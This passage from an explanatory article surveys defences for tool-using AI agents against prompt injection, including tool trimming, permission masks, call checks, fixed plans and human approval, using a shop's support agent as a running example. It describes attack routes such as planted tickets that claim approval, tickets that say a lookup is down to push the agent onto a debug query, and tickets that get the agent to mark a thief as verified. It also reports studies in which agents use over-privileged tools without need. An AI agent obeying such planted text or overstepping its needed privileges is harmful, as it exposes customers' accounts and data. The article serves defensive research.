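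This protection would also produce false alarms for the shop, which would probably outnumber the real attacks. Of the filters in these tests, the Sanitizer offers the best compromise. It stops the fixed attacks with a moderate loss of usefulness, but an informed attacker still succeeds 30% of the time. Supabase reported much the same about its own warnings and classifiers. A filter like this could reasonably screen tickets for an agent that can do little harm, but a 30% failure rate is far too high if the filter is the only thing preventing a stranger from triggering the debug query.

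## Experiments on limiting the tools

A company can also accept that some planted text will get through and make sure the agent can't carry out harmful tool calls. Suppose the shop receives 10,000 hostile tickets that look like parcel enquiries but contain instructions to reset a stranger's password. Its filter misses 5% of them, so 500 reach the model. The model follows the instructions in 2% of those and makes 10 harmful calls.

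| What the shop changes | Harmful reset calls |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 |
| The filter misses half as many tickets | 5 |
| The model obeys half as often | 5 |
| Both improvements together | 2.5 |
| The agent has no reset tool when it handles parcel enquiries | 0 |

The zero doesn't depend on the 5% or the 2%, both of which an attacker may be able to raise by rewording his tickets. But it applies only to resets attempted through parcel enquiries. An attacker can instead open a ticket about a lost password, for which the agent may need the reset tool. No customer's ticket requires the debug query, so the shop can remove that tool from the support agent.

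### Removing tools that a task doesn't need

AgenTRIM, a system by Betser and colleagues, adjusts which tools an agent can use at each step. Before the agent is deployed, software lists its tools, runs the agent to confirm that each one exists, and labels each by risk. By default, a tool is high-risk if it changes something and low-risk if it only reads. During a task, the agent proposes its next calls, and AgenTRIM decides which tools stay available. If the agent proposes only low-risk calls, it keeps all the low-risk tools. If it proposes only high-risk calls, it keeps just the tools it asked for. If it proposes both kinds at once, the high-risk calls have to wait.

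This filtering alone wouldn't stop a hijacked agent that proposed only a password reset, so AgenTRIM has a second language model judge each high-risk call. The judge receives the call and a short summary of the task's progress, but not the agent's reasoning. Another model writes that summary from the user's request, the calls so far and their results. One of those results is the ticket, so planted text might still influence the summary and, through it, the judge.

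Betser and colleagues tested AgenTRIM with AgentDojo's fixed attacks. GPT-4o acted as the judge for all three agents in the table.

| Agent's model | Attacks succeeded without AgenTRIM | With AgenTRIM | Ordinary tasks completed without AgenTRIM | With AgenTRIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24.3% | 2.3% | 71.1% | 77.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 35.9% | 2.9% | 67.4% | 66.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 49.2% | 4.3% | 70.1% | 72.2% |

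The GPT-4o agent completed more tasks with AgenTRIM than without it, probably because the progress summaries helped. The ordinary agent sometimes got stuck calling the same tool repeatedly, and AgenTRIM completed far fewer tasks without the summaries. The extra model calls made the agent about 1.85 times slower and doubled its cost. AgentDojo includes a simpler filter, in which a model picks the tools once at the start. This filter reduced the attack success rate to 4.6%, but the agent completed only 62.8% of ordinary tasks.

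Most of the attacks that still succeeded against AgenTRIM aimed to make the agent visit a certain website. The agent did so in about half of the 21 tasks that contained this instruction. AgenTRIM classed visiting a website as low-risk because the action only reads data, so the judge never examined the call.

The shop's debug query also only reads data. Under the default labels, an agent that looked up a parcel would keep the debug query too, and could run it without the judge's approval. The judge could intervene only when the agent tried to send the rows in a reply. Betser and colleagues acknowledge that reading can be high-risk, for example with medical records, and a company can change the labels. It would have to relabel tools selectively, because the agent completed far fewer tasks when the researchers labelled every tool high-risk.

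PRISM, by Luo and colleagues, chooses the tools before the agent starts. It works out which tools a task needs by taking them away in a test environment and checking whether the agent still succeeds. For each tool, the calculation is

necessity = chance of success with the tool − chance of success without it

The operations assistant with 47 tools shows why removing tools and measuring the success rate is better than counting how often an agent uses each one. One of its regular jobs is to find a failed software release in the logs and file a bug report. The success rate fell from 93% to 5% when the researchers removed the tool for reading cloud files, and to 8% without the tool for creating bug reports. Removing the tool for running system commands made no measurable difference, as the agent read copies of the logs another way. Researchers who counted calls would have kept this powerful tool,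 because the agent had used it in 31% of runs to search the logs.

There are too many possible sets of tools to test them all, so PRISM tests a sample and trains a model on the results to predict whether a given set is sufficient. It then groups similar tasks into roles and gives each role a permission mask, a list that marks every tool as allowed or forbidden. When a new task arrives, a router assigns it a role from the task description alone, before the agent has read any outside text. Ordinary software, which the paper assumes is trustworthy, enforces the mask.

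Across three sets of tests, PRISM cut the average number of available tools from 45.7 to 9.9. The agents completed 78.2% of tasks, compared with 79.4% when they had every tool, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In 486 of AgentDojo's attack cases, PRISM cut the share in which the agent took at least one high-risk action from 58.2% to 6.1%. This measure differs from AgenTRIM's attack success rate, so the two systems' results aren't directly comparable.

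Most of the remaining failures occurred in tasks that needed a tool that changes something. If the user's task requires sending an email, PRISM can't remove the email tool, and planted text may still affect what the agent sends. For the AgentDojo cases, the researchers counted only tools that write, send or execute as high-risk, so the 6.1% excludes attacks that just make an agent read something. The mask can still remove unnecessary reading tools.

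Luo and colleagues caution that their simulated tools return a narrower range of results than real tools do, so a set of tools that worked in testing may not be enough in real use. A company would also have to update the roles for new kinds of task.

The router made the right choice 94.6% of the time. If every mistake gave a parcel enquiry the reset tool, the 10 harmful calls in the invented example would fall to about 0.5 instead of zero. A more serious problem is that "handle ticket 5512" doesn't show whether the ticket concerns a parcel or a password. The shop would have to sort tickets by their text or by a category the customer picks from a menu, and the attacker controls both. He could choose "account problem" to get the reset tool. Removing tools would still protect the shop well against the debug query, because no category would include it.

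### Leaving the choice to the agent

An easier alternative is to keep all the tools connected and tell the agent to use the least powerful one that will do the job. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested how agents choose tools when nobody is attacking them. Each of their 544 simulated scenarios has a task and six tools that can each complete it, but three of the tools have more authority than the task needs. For example, an agent might change an employee's manager through the normal personnel system or by writing directly to the database. The weaker tools return temporary errors, such as a failed connection, to test whether the agent tries again or switches to a more powerful tool.

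Six of the eleven models used a more powerful tool in over 30% of scenarios without first trying every weaker one. The rate was 64.9% for the small model Qwen3-8B and below 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. GPT-5.2 started with a more powerful tool in only 5 scenarios, switched to one after trying one weaker tool in 13, and did so after trying two in 35.

The same thing could happen in the shop with a ticket that contains no planted text. If the order lookup timed out, the agent might run the debug query to find the parcel and bring other customers' rows into its context. An attacker could try to encourage this by writing that the lookup is out of service.

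Training a model to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably make it choose weaker tools. When Yang and colleagues tested one such method on two small models, both became much more likely to refuse harmful tasks, but unnecessary use of powerful tools fell only from 68.8% to 62.5% in one and rose from 50.4% to 60.7% in the other. Training specifically to choose weaker tools worked better, reducing Qwen3-8B's rate of unnecessary use from 64.9% to 27.0% with little effect on its general ability.

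In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) instead labelled each tool's description with its type of access and a privilege cost from 1 to 10, then reran the 544 scenarios on eight models. They also tested an instruction to prefer tools with minimal permissions and, after an error, to retry at the same privilege level first. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-397B, the model that improved most.

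| What the agent received | Used a powerful tool before trying all the weaker ones | Used a powerful tool at any point | Completed the task without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

Labels alone halved the rate in the first column of results but barely changed the other two. In most cases, the agent tried each of the three weaker tools once, got a temporary error each time, and then used a powerful one, although retrying any weaker tool would have worked. The instruction was more useful because it told the agent to retry. A control note giving each tool's typical response time didn't reduce the use of powerful tools in any model, so the benefit came from the information about privilege and not just from the extra text.

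Some models avoided powerful tools but often left the task unfinished. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually tried each weaker tool once and then stopped to report the errors, so it completed only 19.9% of tasks when given no labels or instructions. With the instruction, it completed 32.0%. Even with the most effective combination, five of the eight models completed fewer than a third of the tasks without using a powerful tool.

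Parkinson and colleagues therefore recommend using labels alongside enforcement, not instead of it. Their agents' only reason to misuse the powerful tools was a few temporary errors. An agent that has accepted an attacker's instructions would have a stronger reason, and a label wouldn't prevent it from calling those tools.

### Checking each call

A call check blocks only the tool calls that break a rule, so an agent can keep a powerful tool for legitimate work. Progent (Shi et al., 2025) enforces such rules through policies that developers write. For the shop, a policy could allow a password reset only if the destination address matched the one on file.

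The rules can be too loose to stop an attack or too strict to allow legitimate work. When Luo and colleagues tested Progent, they wrote policies for each type of task by following its documentation. With these policies, agents carried out a high-risk action in 20.5% of the AgentDojo attack cases and completed 76.3% of ordinary tasks across all three sets of tests. The researchers found that the policies disrupted tasks they hadn't anticipated when writing them. Because the results depend so much on who writes the rules, and here a rival team wrote them, more careful policies might do better.

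*NetInjectBench* compares a call check with several other defences for agents that help run computer networks. Each agent receives a task from an operator and a piece of outside text, such as a ticket or log entry, and then chooses one of six simulated tools. The most powerful tool changes a device's configuration. Half of the 80 attack scenarios contain obvious instructions to ignore the rules. The others make more plausible claims, such as that a manager has already approved the change.

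The call check ignores these claims. It looks in a separate change-management system, where an attacker can't write, and allows the change only if a record there shows that

- someone has approved it and the maintenance period is open;
- the tool, device and configuration all match the approved ones;
- the change has a request number.

If anything is missing, the software runs a safe action instead, such as fetching logs. The researchers tested three small models on every attack, making 240 attempts in total. They also included 10 legitimate changes, because a defence that blocked everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

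| Defence | Attacks that led to an unsafe call | Approved changes carried out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5% | 100% |
| Warning in the prompt | 25.6% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | 18.3% | Not tested |
| Second model as judge | 10.0% | Not tested |
| Fixed allowlist | 5.0% | 0% |
| Call check | 0% | 100% |

The fixed allowlist permits every tool except the one that changes configurations. It blocked all the attacks that used that tool, but also every legitimate change. The remaining 5% were 12 attempts in which planted text made the agent read a sensitive map of the network. All 12 succeeded, as they had with no defence, because the allowlist still permitted tools that read data. A shop that blocked password resets but left the debug query connected would make the same mistake. The call check stopped the 12 attempts because it also had a rule for sensitive reads.

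The call check's perfect score is partly a result of the design, because none of the attacks had a matching approval record. The check would have refused the configuration changes however persuasive the text was. Even after 240 attempts without a failure, the true failure rate for attacks like these could be as high as about 1.6%. The test is better evidence that the software works as intended, especially since the check also refused 90 calls whose approval records the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The test can't show what would happen if an attacker changed the approval records.

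*NetInjectBench* also stops after a single tool call, so it doesn't test an agent that makes a harmless query, reads planted text in the result and then makes a harmful call. The models have only 7 to 8 billion parameters, so the 82.5% is weak evidence of how often current leading models would obey. The check depends less on the model because it applies the same rules to every proposed call.

### Arguments that the model can't fill in

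In the shop, the agent often needs a tool but shouldn't decide whose account the tool acts on. Microsoft's *LLM Prompt Injection Considerations With Tool Use* (2024), a post by one of its engineers, gives an early account of how to separate using a tool from choosing the account. In its example, a customer asks an assistant to find her grocery purchases between January and March. A carelessly built assistant has the model fill in every argument of the search, including the customer's user number. If she tells the assistant to treat her as user 456, the model may put that number in the call.

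The solution is to remove the user number from the arguments the model supplies. The model still chooses the dates and the search word, but ordinary code takes the user number from the customer's login, so the customer can't change whose purchases the tool searches by typing a different number.

The shop could make a similar change to its reset tool:

| | The call that the model generates | Where the account and address come from |
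|---|---|---|
| Before | `reset_password(account="[VICTIM]", send_to="[ADDRESS]")` | The model, which has read the ticket |
| After | `reset_password()` | The verified customer on the ticket and the address on file |

A planted ticket might still make the agent call this tool, but the link would go to the registered address of whoever opened the ticket. The reply tool could also take its ticket number from the software, so planted text couldn't make the agent send a message to someone else's ticket.

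Like Quarkslab's check on patient records, this works only if the software can reliably identify the customer who opened the ticket. A login is enough, but a name or an address in an email isn't.

The debug query is harder to restrict in this way, because the model writes the whole query and can include any table. The shop would have to replace it with narrower tools or run it under a database role that can read only one customer's rows. Microsoft recommends also passing the user's identity to the service behind the tool, so that the service can refuse a request for someone else's data even if the assistant's code contains a mistake. If the service receives only the assistant's identity, an attacker may be able to try other users' numbers one by one.

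The post reports no measurements and says that the method prevents only one class of attack. Planted text could still affect the search term, the wording of a reply or the choice of tool. But the change is small and barely limits the agent, which rarely has a good reason to choose whose account to use.

### Planning before reading

Another way to keep planted text from adding a tool call is to choose the calls before any model with tool access reads the text. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* describes this as the plan-then-execute pattern. A clerk might ask the agent to tell the customer on ticket 5512 where her latest parcel is. The agent would plan to find the customer, look up her latest order and post a reply, and the software would run only those steps. If the ticket also contained a request for a debug query, the software would not run it because the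 plan has no step for it.

Planted text can still affect the content of the planned steps. If the agent takes the order number from the ticket, the attacker can supply someone else's. If the agent writes the reply after reading the ticket, the attacker can affect its wording. The plan therefore needs to limit the arguments passed to each tool as well as which tools the agent can call.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, combines the two. One language model turns the user's request into a short program without reading any outside text. A second model, which can't call tools, reads the outside text and can extract values such as an order number. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks whether a tool may use it. If a reply contained database rows that the ticket's author had no right to read, the software could block it.

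Estimates of how much CaMeL reduces agents' usefulness vary widely. Luo and colleagues found that agents using it completed 77.1% of tasks, compared with 79.4% with no restrictions. Betser and colleagues report that it prevents most attacks but that agents complete far fewer tasks. They took their figures from another team's paper and warn that differences between models make such comparisons approximate.

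Stanley, Verma and colleagues (2026) explain in *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* why a fixed plan can reduce the success rate. An agent normally revises its approach as it learns more, but CaMeL has to anticipate every necessary call. For example, a plan that only looks up a parcel's location wouldn't include a refund if the parcel turned out to be lost.

An open-ended request such as "handle ticket 5512" gives the planner even less information. The shop could write several fixed plans and let a model that reads the ticket choose among them. The attacker could then influence the choice, but he couldn't add a step that none of the plans contained.

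Stanley and colleagues built GAAP, a system that lets an agent revise its plan after reading outside text but tracks each item of private data, including data the agent gives to one service and later gets back from it. Before the agent sends an item to a new recipient, GAAP checks whether the user has allowed it. In the researchers' tests, GAAP blocked every attack that tried to disclose private data and reduced task success by at most 10%.

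GAAP protects only the confidentiality of data. A similar system in the shop might stop a reply from disclosing the debug query's rows, but it wouldn't necessarily prevent an unauthorised refund or a deleted account, because neither has to disclose any data.

### Asking a person

GAAP prompts the user when it has no saved answer about a recipient. PRISM also requests confirmation when its router is uncertain which tools a task needs, which happened in 6.8% of sessions. Human approval suits cases like these because the company doesn't have to write a rule for every situation in advance. The clerk may also know something that isn't available to the software, such as that the customer has just phoned about her account.

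People who approve many harmless requests may stop reading them. If the shop handled 1,000 tickets a day and its system asked for approval as often as PRISM did, clerks would receive 68 requests a day, nearly all of them legitimate. A clerk who had approved several hundred in a row might well approve the next one out of habit. Supabase expects developers who have to confirm every tool call to do the same. PRISM's 6.8% measures how often the system asked, not whether people would have answered correctly.

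GAAP saves each of the user's answers, so it doesn't ask again about sending the same item to the same recipient. This should reduce fatigue, but it also makes mistakes last longer. If a user carelessly allowed a document to be sent to an attacker, the software could send it to the attacker again without asking. Users can change their saved permissions, but they would first have to notice the mistake.

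The approval request should also tell the clerk what is unusual about the call, as in "Send a reset link for this account to an address that isn't on file?" A clerk who sees only "Allow password reset?" has almost nothing to check. Ordinary software should write the question from the call's actual arguments, because an agent that has followed planted text might describe the reset as routine.

But if the software can detect that the address is wrong, it could simply block the request. Approval is more useful for rare actions that need judgement, such as an unusually large refund, than for checks that software can make reliably.

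### When the reset is the task

Some customers have forgotten their passwords, so an agent that handles their tickets needs the reset tool, and a plan for the task has to include it. Because a thief can send an identical request, the shop must verify who is asking, outside the model, before the reset goes ahead.

The agent could start the process by asking the shop's software to send a code to the address on file. The customer would enter the code on a web page, and the software would record that she had passed the check. The reset tool would run only if that record existed. The model could explain the process and answer questions, but nothing in a ticket could make it skip the check, because the software would do the checking. Meta intended its software to make a similar check on Instagram, but the code that should have compared the two addresses failed.

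Betser and colleagues tested whether AgenTRIM could enforce requirements of this kind. They wrote three rules, each allowing a certain tool to run only together with a particular safety tool. When the safety tools weren't available, an ordinary agent broke the rules every time, while AgenTRIM never did. When they were available, AgenTRIM always used the right one. The test used ordinary requests, not attempts to get around the rules, and AgenTRIM relies on language models for some of its decisions. A check inside the reset tool would be more dependable, since it would run on every call.

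The strict check would also reject honest customers who had lost access to their old email accounts, and the shop would need a slower process for them. If the shop instead let the agent make exceptions for convincing stories, a thief could get past the check by making one up.

The record of a passed check needs the same protection as the approval records in *NetInjectBench*. If the agent's debug query could write to the database, planted text could lead the agent to mark the thief as verified, and the reset tool would then accept his request.
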